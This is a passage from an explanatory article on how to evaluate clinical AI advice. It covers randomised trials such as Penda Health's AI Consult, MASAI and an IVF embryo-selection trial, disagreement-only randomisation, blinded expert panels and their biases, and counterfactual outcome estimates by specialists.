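The AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but its overall result is worse because most of its patients attend the high-risk clinic. The real trial also split patients unevenly within clinics. The Pipeline clinic contributed 90 patients to the AI group and 585 to the control group, while Kawangware contributed 329 and 24. If failures were more common at the clinics with more AI patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. A few clinicians with unusually many failures could have the same effect, and the adjustment also limits their influence.

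The adjusted result was the trial's main analysis and is the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to fewer than 200 failures. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. These are not 14 independent results, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. The difference of 32 is a small share of the 9,691 patients, but it is large compared with the roughly 100 failures in each group.

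### Did patients benefit?

The trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂ at the usual 5% threshold, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. An odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a smaller fall, from 2.0% to about 1.5%. Detecting that fall takes about 10,800 patients per group, or 16,200 with the trial's design effect of 1.5. That is 32,400 patients in total, about three and a half times the number they analysed. If the true fall was half a percentage point, their trial had about a one in three chance of detecting it.

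Differences in rarer outcomes are even harder to detect. In the AI group, 14 patients were hospitalised or died, compared with 17 in the control group. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR the number was about 139,000.

The tool may also have had less chance to work than in the first study. Clinicians received no extra incentives to use it. In 1,000 visits with red alerts, physicians rated 92% of the AI's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% and partly in another 57.3%. Clinicians in the control group may have been better than usual. Both studies drew on the same clinics, so some of them could have used AI Consult in the first study and remembered what they learned. Clinicians in the two groups also worked in the same buildings,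 and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool.

Some evidence also supports the simpler explanation that the advice did little for patients. The trial found no clear change in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with fever, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. These comparisons were small, but they measured specific actions rather than the overall quality of a record. The software also let clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes, so a written plan could improve more than the treatment did. Average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the language model cost.

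In the first study, rated errors seem only loosely tied to patients' short-term health. Physicians found a treatment error in more than half of visits, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the telephone were not feeling better. Many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Even if treatment failures fell by the same 13% as rated treatment errors, the failure rate would drop only from 2.0% to about 1.74%. A trial would need about 43,000 patients per group to detect that drop, before allowing for clustering.

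Some benefits would not show up within 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold. After AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate, Njeri listened to his heart, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. Njeri said the boy would have gone home without the alert. A boy sent home with an undiagnosed defect could still recover from the cold within 14 days and count as a treatment success.

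The results make a very large short-term benefit unlikely, but they are compatible with a modest benefit or none. They also show that a panel's preference for one group's records is not enough to establish that the group had better outcomes. A larger trial could determine whether decision support reduces treatment failures, but it would need longer follow-up to detect cases like the boy's.

### Breast screening, stroke and insulin

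Trials in other fields have produced clearer results, partly because their outcomes are more common or easier to measure.

The largest of these is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening that randomised 105,934 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and also helped them detect cancers. The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. Such cases reveal some of the cancers that screening missed.

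There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The 12% reduction could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a margin set in advance. That margin was 20% more interval cancers, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. Since AI also reduced the radiologists' workload, non-inferiority was a useful result.

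Screening with AI also detected a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%. The published rates imply that it found about 75 more cancers than standard screening, but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have found, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up can help distinguish the two.

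The clearest success is GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a stroke trial in China. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports on 21,603 patients at 77 hospitals, 38 of which received the system. According to the American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024), patients at those 38 hospitals had significantly fewer vascular events within three months, and the quality of their care improved. BMJ Group reported that the researchers see particular promise for regions with few resources.

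Randomising whole hospitals kept doctors in the control group away from the tool, but it also made the clusters large, at about 280 patients each. If patients at the same hospital were as alike as the Penda trial's planners assumed for patients of the same clinician, the design effect would be about 2.6, and the 21,603 patients would provide as much statistical information as about 8,400 unrelated patients. The sample was still large enough to detect the difference. The intervention had several parts, and the hospitals knew they were using it. The trial therefore supports the programme as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI's recommendations.

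An insulin trial came closer to testing the recommendations themselves. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomised 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. For five days, either the software recommended each patient's insulin doses or a senior specialist set them. Physicians had to approve the software's doses but accepted 752 of 760 (98.9%), so the trial came close to comparing the AI alone with the expert alone.

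Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range for blood glucose, compared with 73.6% in the specialists' group. The difference was 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0, the lower end of which was well above the non-inferiority margin of −6. The trial needed so few patients because a sensor measured each patient's glucose throughout, whereas each patient in the Penda trial contributed a single yes-or-no outcome, which was nearly always no.

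However, glucose over five days is only an indirect measure of outcomes that matter to patients, such as eye and kidney damage. The result also does not extend to every product sold as AI for insulin. The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* covers systems ranging from dose advice to automated delivery, and warns that "AI-assisted" is not a single kind of technology.

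### Randomising only the disagreements

A trial can lose much of its statistical power when the AI and the expert often agree, even if the AI makes every decision in its group. *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) had this problem. It randomly assigned 1,066 women having fertility treatment to have either AI or an embryologist choose which embryo to transfer. The pregnancy rate was 46.5% with the AI's choice and 48.2% with the embryologist's, a difference of −1.7 percentage points (interval −7.7 to 4.3). The trial therefore could not rule out a loss greater than its margin of 5 points.

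In the AI group, the researchers also recorded which embryo the standard method would have chosen. The two methods chose the same embryo for 344 of 523 women (65.8%), who would have received it in either group. Any real difference had to come from the other 34.2%, so an overall difference of −1.7 points corresponds to about −5 points among those women. Illingworth and colleagues calculated that showing non-inferiority would take about 7,800 women if the true difference was −1.7 points, which they considered impractical.

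A more direct design randomises the action only when the AI and the expert disagree:

1. The expert records a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.
2. If the two agree, the patient receives that treatment and does not enter the comparison.
3. If they disagree, the expert says whether both options are acceptable. If not, the expert's choice stands.
4. If both are acceptable, chance determines which one the patient receives.

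This supplies the outcomes missing from the 300 disputed cases in the first example, without the unmeasured confounding that affects past records. The next table gives the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if the AI's action lowers the rate of bad outcomes in disputed cases from 20% to 15%.

| What chance determines | Bad outcomes compared | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
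| The action, in disagreements only | 20% and 15% | 6,000 screened, of whom 1,800 are randomised |
| Whether the expert or the AI decides every case | 13% and 11.5% | 15,000 |
| Whether the expert sees advice and follows it in 40% of disagreements | 13% and 12.4% | 97,000 |

The number in the last row would be higher if it accounted for clustering. A hospital that wants to know whether buying the software will help its patients needs the third trial, however large, because the first does not show what clinicians will do with the advice.

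Much of the saving in the first row comes from knowing where the AI and the expert disagree. A trial that randomised every case could achieve nearly the same precision with 6,000 patients if it recorded both choices for every patient, before treatment and in the same way in both groups, and compared only the disputed cases. Randomising only the disputed cases also reduces the number of patients researchers need to follow up from 6,000 to 1,800.

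IVF would suit this design well because the embryos are all usable and either choice is usually acceptable. A trial confined to disagreements would need to screen about 2,700 women and randomise about 900 of them, by the same calculation that gave 7,800.

Treatment decisions are harder to randomise because experts will sometimes consider the AI's recommendation unsafe. The nurse Adam Hart would not have let chance decide whether a woman with a dialysis catheter received fluids. If experts refused to randomise half of the 300 disputed cases, the outcomes of the AI's action in those 150 would remain unknown, and the range for the AI alone would still be 15 points wide. Researchers would also have to screen twice as many patients. But the trial would fully evaluate a more cautious policy, in which the AI decides only when the expert finds both options acceptable.

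The average result could also hide differences between kinds of disagreement. In the earlier example, the AI did better than the expert when it recommended the drug and worse when it recommended monitoring. Researchers could detect this by analysing the two kinds separately, but the trial would need enough patients in each group.

### When a newer model replaces the one in the trial

Developers often replace a model before its trial results are published. MASAI finished enrolling women in December 2022 and published its main result in January 2026. The delay was partly because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. The insulin trial ended in September 2022, and its results were published in May 2025. In July 2025, the month the Penda trial stopped enrolling patients, OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reported that a newer model, o3, had doubled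 GPT-4o's score on a test of health questions.

Members of the IVF trial's team wrote in The Conversation (2024) that randomised trials may not be the best way to study technology that changes so fast. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. But a better model does not guarantee better results for patients. At Penda, the reduction in rated treatment errors grew after the coaching began, even though the clinics kept using GPT-4o.

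An old trial can still limit what a new model's effect could be. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, run the new model on the saved records of patients from the old trial. They know what happened to each patient under the old arrangements, and they know the correct answer that the model should have given, such as the true diagnosis. The bounds rest on these assumptions:

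- For the same patient, a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.
- Clinicians rely more on models that perform better for that kind of patient. A better model's correct predictions therefore help at least as much as another model's, and its mistakes do at least as much harm.
- A neutral output, such as no alert, leaves the clinician acting as if there were no model.

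Suppose a hospital has records for 1,000 patients treated without AI and wants to assess a new diagnostic alert.

| New model's output | Patients | Bad outcomes without AI | Possible bad outcomes with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct alert | 120 | 60 | 0 to 60 |
| False alert | 80 | 8 | 8 to 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 108 (10.8%) | 48 to 180 (4.8% to 18%) |

If nothing were known about which alerts were correct, the possible rate of bad outcomes would range from 4% to 24%. When the only records are from patients treated without AI, the range always includes the existing rate, so those records can never prove that the new model helps. A trial of an older model can narrow the range. If that model had correctly flagged the same 120 patients and only 30 of them had bad outcomes, at most 30 would have bad outcomes when a better model correctly flagged them, and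 the top of the range would fall to 15%. False alerts remain the main source of uncertainty because clinicians may trust the better model more when it is wrong, and the older model's trial sets no limit on the resulting harm.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated defendants based on the Dane County bail data, scoring outcomes from 0 to 1. For a retrained model, the bounds ran from 0.616 to 0.737, and the true value was 0.728. An earlier method by Chen and Oberst, which did not use the correctness of individual predictions, gave a range three times as wide. When the new model raised alerts for 80% of defendants, compared with 28% for the old model, the gap between the bounds widened to 0.331. The true value was inside the bounds in every experiment, but the researchers had programmed the simulated judges to respond more strongly to more precise models, as the second assumption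 requires.

Data from the old trial can refute the assumptions but not prove them. For example, researchers can look at patients for whom one tested model was right and another was wrong. If these patients did worse on average with the model that was right, the first assumption is false. Even if the assumption passes this test, it may not hold for a new model.

The method is best suited to diagnosis, where doctors can often establish the correct answer later. With treatment recommendations, no one sees what would have happened under the treatment not given. Even a correct diagnosis can lead to harm. An AI might correctly detect a small clot in the lung of a patient like Dr. Parker's, and a doctor who trusted it might prescribe blood thinners that cause a fatal bleed.

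## Blind judgement by expert panels

When nobody can establish the correct treatment, researchers can ask a panel of specialists which recommendation they think is better, without telling them whether a human or an AI made each one. The panel's opinion takes the place of the missing outcome. A panel can also rate the AI's advice alone, including advice that no patient ever received, and researchers can convene a new panel whenever a new model appears.

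### How to set up a panel

Researchers first choose the cases, ideally by taking every case in a period or a random sample. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on lung cancer, instead gave two oncologists 50 cases, 30 of which came from cases where the AI systems had disagreed with one another. Such a sample is useful for studying hard decisions, but it can't show how often the AI is right in ordinary practice.

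The AI and the expert should have the same information, and the raters should see that information and nothing later. Whoever writes the case summary can bias the result by stressing the facts that support the expert's choice. To guard against this, a Turkish study of gynaecological cancer had a researcher who did not know the doctors' decision write each summary.

Next, the researchers remove names and other signs of authorship and shuffle the recommendations. Raters can then compare two recommendations side by side or score each one separately. A side-by-side choice picks up small differences but doesn't show whether both options are bad. *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026) used separate scores. Five oncologists rated 237 plans for 79 patients. Each patient had one plan from oncologists and two from language models. The raters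 scored each plan from 1 to 5 on correctness, currency, safety, readability and completeness, and the analysis allowed for strict raters and difficult cases.

When raters disagree, researchers can take a vote, ask them to discuss the case, or leave the disagreement in the data, as *OpenMTB-Audit* did. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let one confident person decide for everyone, so raters should record their own scores first.

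Finally, the researchers report how far the raters agreed. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two raters who each approve 90% of plans would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a κ of only 0.17.

### What panels have preferred

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) studied 461 real visits to a virtual urgent care clinic for common complaints such as coughs and urinary infections. Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, ran the clinic with the technology company K Health. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat, and K Health's software suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video.

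The treating physicians' decisions matched the AI's recommendations in 262 visits and differed in 199. Four experienced physicians shared the rating of all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the agreements, weighted to represent all 262. They rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and potentially harmful in 2.8%, compared with 67.1% and 4.6% for the treating physicians' decisions. The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the treating physician in 11.3%, so the AI scored higher in about 65% of the visits where their scores differed.

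Most of that lead came from urinary complaints, where the AI scored higher in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. For respiratory complaints, the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%. The results exclude 133 visits in which the software withheld its advice because it could not determine with confidence whether the patient needed an emergency department.

The physicians in this comparison fall somewhere between experts alone and experts with AI, because they could see the software's suggestions by scrolling down and nobody knows how many did. The panel was not blind, because the two sets of recommendations had such different formats that the raters knew which was which. Employees of K Health, which paid for the study, also took part in the rating.

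Two cancer studies from 2026 did hide the source, and they reached opposite conclusions about the same model, ChatGPT-5. *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5 and a Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.1, with the plans that oncologists had recorded at a hospital in Inner Mongolia. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* (Asoglu, Kose and colleagues, 2026), the Turkish study mentioned above, compared ChatGPT-5 with the decisions of a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists from several fields agree on a patient's treatment. The table puts both sets of scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

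| | Cases | Raters | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 213 | 3 | 4.65 | 4.91 | 3.82 |
| Asoglu and colleagues | 242 | 2 | 4.48 | not tested | 4.68 |

ChatGPT-5 scored about the same in both studies, while the doctors' scores differed by nearly a full point. Different raters may use a scale differently, but a plausible reading is that ChatGPT-5's plans are better than those from routine records and slightly worse than a board's consensus. Several flaws in the two designs, described below, could also explain the contrast.

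Asoglu and colleagues also put each case to ChatGPT-5 three times on the same day. Its main recommendations were identical all three times in only 37.2% of cases. A panel that rates one answer per case is therefore rating a single sample of the model's output, and the model might have recommended something else if asked again that day.

Outside medicine, the best-known example is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other members of the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a human and a model, spending over an hour on each comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since, but OpenAI had not published a GDPval score for one of them, GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes'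 *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

### What a preference rate can mean

How often a panel prefers the AI depends on the quality of the advice and on the raters' ability to recognise it. Let t be the share of disagreements in which the AI's action is truly better. Raters recognise the better action with probability a when it is the AI's and e when it is the expert's. Then:

share preferring the AI = t·a + (1 − t)·(1 − e)

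Suppose the AI's action is better in 60% of disagreements.

| Raters | Recognise the AI's better action | Recognise the expert's better action | Prefer the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 70% | 70% | 54% |
| Inclined towards familiar choices | 50% | 90% | 34% |

In the second row, the AI is usually right, but a reader would conclude that the expert is. The 34% alone doesn't show which is right more often. If the raters recognised the better decision 70% of the time, whether it was the AI's or the expert's, the same result would mean that the AI was better in only 10% of disagreements.

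In the Lima study of antibiotics, specialists preferred the AI's choice in 92.7% of disagreements. Under the formula, this rate is a weighted average of a and 1 − e, so at least one of them must be 92.7% or higher. The specialists therefore almost always picked the AI's choice when it was better, or almost always picked it when it was worse, or both. A shared tendency to favour guideline drugs could explain the second possibility.

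Even a perfect panel's preferences wouldn't show whether following the AI leads to better outcomes overall, because a preference doesn't measure how much is at stake. Suppose that in 90 of 100 disagreements the AI's action lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 1 percentage point, and in the other 10 it raises the risk by 20 points. A perfect panel would prefer the AI's action 90% of the time, yet following the AI would cause about one extra bad outcome per 100 disagreements. Patwardhan and colleagues looked for such cases by asking additional experts how bad GPT-5's work was when it lost a comparison. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use.

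### Style, length and failed blinding

Graders can sometimes recognise who produced a piece of work even when the name is removed. Patwardhan and colleagues cleaned the file names but left the work itself unchanged, and they acknowledge that graders may have recognised the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

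Presentation can also affect the verdict directly. Claude Opus 4.1, the overall winner, was especially good at layout, and GPT-5 at accuracy. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a prompt that mainly told it to check its formatting, its win rate rose by 5 points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, because the prompt also told it to check for correctness. Good layout is part of the job when the task is a slide deck, but it has no bearing on whether a patient should take blood thinners.

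Length is especially likely to bias ratings when only one side writes for the panel. Li and colleagues told the models to include doses, cycles, surgery, radiotherapy and precautions, and the raters scored completeness of supportive care and risk warnings. The oncologists had written their plans for the hospital's records, without such instructions. The models may have gained points for saying more. However, they also recommended different treatments, and only 24% of DeepSeek's plans were at least 60% similar to the oncologist's.

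An editor can reduce this problem by putting every recommendation into the same short form, such as drug, dose, duration, tests and referrals. Researchers can also check whether the blinding worked. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which tests software that writes reports on rare diseases, showed 32 clinicians five pairs of reports each and asked which report in each pair they preferred and which an AI had written. Raters who identify the AI report about half the time are doing no better than chance.

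Raters who correctly guess which advice came from the AI are not necessarily biased, since they may have recognised it by its mistakes. A stronger check is to rewrite the AI's advice in the expert's style and the expert's in the AI's, then show these versions to half the raters and the originals to the rest. If both halves prefer the same style rather than the same treatment, they are judging how the advice is written.

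### Knowing what happened next

Raters who know how the patient fared may judge the decision by its result. The record shows what happened after the expert's action but not what would have happened after the AI's, so only the expert can look careless because the patient died or wise because the patient recovered. Researchers can prevent this by giving raters a record that ends at the moment of decision.

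Later medical knowledge causes a less obvious version of the same problem. The patients in the breast cancer study began treatment between January 2022 and October 2024, but the raters used 2025 editions of the guidelines, and the models answered in October 2025. An oncologist in 2022 could not have followed advice published later, so the doctors' low score may partly reflect when they wrote their plans.

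The Turkish study had the opposite imbalance. Its cases ran until December 2025, but ChatGPT-5's training data ended in June 2024. The model did worst in cases that called for new drugs, where knowledge up to 18 months out of date would hurt most. Together the two mismatches could explain some of the difference between the studies. A fair panel would use the guidelines in force on the day of each decision and give the AI access to the same ones.

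### What the treating expert knew

The expert who treated the patient may have had a good reason that the raters can't see. The urgent care study had a mild form of this problem. The software gave its advice after the chat, but the physicians also talked to the patient before deciding. When physicians scored higher, the reasons included patients who changed their story during the visit and signs the physician could see on video. But the raters read transcripts instead of watching the recordings, so they would have missed any visible sign that no one mentioned aloud.

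Not knowing the reasons for a decision matters more when the decision is a compromise. Li and colleagues found that the models and the oncologists agreed less as the disease became more advanced. They report that in the most advanced cases, the oncologists prioritized practical constraints such as the cost of treatment to the patient. A rater who compares the plan with a guideline may mark down a doctor for choosing a drug that the patient could afford.

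To fix this, treating experts can write down their reasons, and anything missing from the record, before they see the AI's advice. The AI should then receive the missing facts too. Otherwise the panel's comparison would be unfair, because the expert would have information the AI lacked, such as the presence of a patient's dialysis catheter.

### Shared professional habits

Raters usually have the same training as the experts they judge, and may approve of a choice because they would have made it themselves. In the gynaecological cancer study, both raters worked at the university whose tumour board they were rating, although they had not attended its discussions. They gave the board higher scores than the AI. It is unclear whether raters from another hospital would have done the same.

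Raters' habits can also favour the AI. In the breast cancer study, the top score meant "fully consistent with clinical judgment", so the scale measured agreement with the raters' views, which they formed partly from guidelines. A language model that repeats the guidelines will do well on such a scale whether or not their advice suits the patient.

*Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure experts' bias towards their own conclusions. Radiologists rated the original conclusions of 200 cancer scan reports against conclusions from a specialised AI, without being shown the source. Those who had written the originals slightly preferred their own, though the difference could be due to chance. Independent radiologists had no preference. Any bias was small, but a study with only the original radiologists on its panel could not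 have detected it.

Habits also differ between hospitals. *The imitation game* compared language models with 21 tumour boards that had considered the same five cases of sarcoma, a rare cancer. The boards' recommendations varied widely, so raters from one board would approve of advice that raters from another would reject. Researchers should recruit raters from several hospitals and report each group's ratings separately, so that readers can see whether the result depends on where the raters work.

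### When raters disagree

Zeltzer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.756, far higher than that of the physicians who rated Penda's records. But this kappa is based on the final scores, some of which raters gave after discussing the visit with each other. Whenever the first two raters were more than one level apart on the four-level scale, a third joined them for a discussion. This happened in 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician disagreed, so the raters' independent agreement was much lower in the visits that matter for comparing the two.

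In GDPval, pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time. When new graders reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to a human, they favored GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. If every comparison had a right answer and graders made mistakes independently, 71% agreement would mean that each grader was right about 82% of the time.

When raters share a bias, higher agreement no longer means higher accuracy. In the 60% example, two unbiased raters would agree in 58% of cases and two biased raters in 63%, even though the biased panel gets the answer wrong.

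Extra raters correct random mistakes but not shared ones. Having three unbiased raters vote on each case raises the share preferring the AI from 54% to 56%, closer to the true 60%. With three biased raters, the share falls from 34% to 31%, and a larger biased panel would report the wrong answer with more confidence.

The same caution applies when AI models replace the panel. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks, and reports that this model and two others agreed 72% to 77% of the time. Human graders agree at a similar rate, and AI judges are far cheaper. But the experiments with finance questions showed that language models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between human graders.

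### Recognising advice better than one's own

All these remedies assume that a careful, unbiased specialist can tell which action is better. That becomes doubtful if the AI draws on knowledge the specialist lacks. Some studies are designed in a way that cannot show an AI to be better than specialists. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* used a tumour board's decisions in 300 cases as the reference standard, so an AI could match the board but not outperform it.

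A panel has a better chance, because it is often easier to recognise a good idea than to come up with one. When the AI scored higher in the urgent care study, it was usually because the physician had left out a test, departed from a guideline or failed to refer the patient for an examination in person. A physician in a busy clinic can miss such a step but see its importance at once when someone points it out.

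*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested this with a working tumour board. The board discussed 17 patients as usual, then saw recommendations from two small language models and could revise its decisions. It made a substantial change in one case, after reading in a model's output that nobody had done a follow-up examination. The models' first choice of treatment had matched the board's in only 35% and 41% of cases, so the board had many chances to switch. It may have been right not to, since the models were weak, but the results would look the same if the board could not recognise better advice.

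Panels have the most trouble spotting a better decision when its advantage shows only across many patients. Suppose a new dosing rule reduces deaths from 20% to 15%. It would save one patient in 20, and nothing in an individual record would identify that patient. A specialist who has always used the old dose has no reason to prefer the new one, and may well call it a mistake. Panels are therefore better at catching blunders by the AI or the expert than at discovering that an unfamiliar treatment works.

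Researchers can test how well a panel judges decisions by including some that a randomised trial has already settled, where the raters are unlikely to know the result. This would give estimates of a and e for the formula. Letting the AI explain its advice might also help, though a persuasive explanation can also lead raters to favour a bad recommendation. Even if a panel prefers the AI's decisions, patients may not have better outcomes, as the Penda trial found.

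### Asking what would have happened

A panel can also estimate the counterfactual outcome directly. Doctors have tried this for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When the chance of waking seems very small, doctors and families often withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients treated at one American centre after cardiac arrest. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital, and 340 had a known poor outcome. The other 1,431 either died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest when doctors may have limited their treatment. The recovery rate with continued treatment could be anywhere from 26% to 86%, depending on how many of those 1,431 would have recovered.

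To narrow this range, the researchers recruited 38 specialists from several countries. Groups of three or four met by video, saw a summary of each case with the original brain scans and recordings, and could ask for more details from the patient's record. Each specialist then privately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if life support had continued, choosing one of seven levels ranging from no chance to more than 50%. The project produced 4,381 estimates and took 1,032 hours of specialists' time, about 14 minutes per estimate.

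In 36.2% of cases every specialist put the chance below 1%, and in 15.9% every specialist put it at 1% or more. In the remaining 47.9% the specialists disagreed about whether it reached 1%, a threshold that doctors in earlier research had considered important for such decisions. An estimate above 1% doesn't mean that withdrawing treatment was wrong, because a family may reasonably refuse weeks of intensive care for a small chance.

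The specialists agreed more about larger chances. In 1,228 cases, all of them put the chance of recovery below 10%. If they were right about those patients, the overall recovery rate would be at most 40%, even if all of the other 203 would have recovered. The panel's estimates would thus narrow the range from 26–86% to 26–40%.

That depends on how accurate the estimates are, and Elmer and colleagues could check them only indirectly. When the specialists were given 34 cases again at least a year later, they usually gave the same answer. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The typical estimate for them was above 50%, and none was below 25%. But the specialists saw these patients' records up to discharge, which made the task easier. A specialist who was optimistic about everyone would also have passed, since the test included nobody with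 a known poor outcome.

The specialists also knew that the patients in the main group had died. Those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders, perhaps because they shared its habits or knew its patients better. More troubling, all thirty-eight specialists could be too pessimistic because of how they learned to make such predictions. When doctors withdraw life support from patients with a certain warning sign, those patients die, and each death seems to confirm that patients with the sign had no chance.

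### Using the estimates to test a model

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these estimates to examine models that predict recovery. They had 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 with only the specialists' estimates, and tested each model on the two groups separately. The table shows three of their models. They trained the second and third partly on the specialists' estimates and gave extra weight to patients with known poor outcomes.

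| Weight on estimates and poor outcomes | Pairs ranked correctly (known outcomes) | Squared error (known outcomes) | Average gap from the specialists (unknown outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 88.3% | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy | 88.4% | 0.407 | 5 points |

The second column shows how often each model gave the higher chance of recovery to the patient who recovered, in pairs where only one did. By this common measure, the three models are equally good. Yet for patients whose outcomes nobody saw, the first model's predictions differed from the specialists' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points. A hospital that tested models only on known outcomes would miss this difference, even though predictions for the other patients might decide whether their treatment continues.

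Moving closer to the specialists made the models' forecasts much less accurate. Among patients with a known outcome, 68% recovered. Forecasting 68% for each of them would give a squared error of 0.218, and the second and third models had larger errors than that.

The conflict arises partly because the models used only early facts such as age, heart rhythm and reflexes, while the specialists also saw brain scans. Among patients with similar early facts, many with known outcomes recovered, but the specialists thought that few of the others would have, so one model can't fit both groups. Perhaps doctors withdrew treatment because of signs that the models lacked, or the specialists were too pessimistic. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as a record of what the specialists believed, not as the truth.

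### Adding a panel to off-policy evaluation

Analysts can also use a panel's estimates in the reweighting methods described earlier. In the example where an AI advised treating none of the 1,000 patients, half of the 80 untreated severe patients died, so reweighting assumed that half of the 320 treated ones would have died without treatment.

Suppose a panel reads the records of the 320, up to the moment of treatment, and estimates that 55% of them, or 176, would have died untreated. Adding the 40 deaths among the 80 untreated severe patients and the 24 among the mild ones would give the AI's policy a death rate of 24.0%.

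The analyst can check the panel's accuracy on the 80 untreated patients, whose outcomes the analyst knows and the panel does not. Suppose the panel estimates that 60% of them would die, but 50% did. Its estimate is 10 percentage points too high, so the analyst lowers its estimate for the 320 from 55% to 45%. The estimated death rate under the AI's recommendations is then 20.8%. This is the doubly robust estimator with a panel's judgement in place of a statistical model's prediction.

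The result differs from the 22.4% that reweighting gave because the panel thought the treated patients were less ill than the untreated ones. It may have learned this from nurses' notes that were missing from the analyst's data. A panel can therefore correct for some confounding that reweighting misses. But the analyst must assume that the panel is equally pessimistic about both groups. That assumption fails if, for example, the raters know that most of the treated patients survived.

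The check also needs overlap, with both treated and untreated patients among the severe cases. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, there would be no untreated ones on whom to test the panel, and the analyst would have to use its estimate unchecked. The analyst can still calculate how wrong the panel would have to be to change the conclusion. Here the AI's policy is worse than the doctors' unless fewer than 30% of the 320 would have died untreated, which is 25 percentage points below the panel's original estimate.

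## Wargames and simulated patients

An expert panel can only give its opinion of an action nobody took, but a simulation supplies a result for every action, so researchers can try both the expert's choice and the AI's recommendation on the same case. The result may come from written rules, umpires, people playing the other side, or a computer model. Whoever writes the rules or builds the model decides what the missing outcome would have been. ICU-Sepsis, for example, gives rare doses the average effect of common ones.

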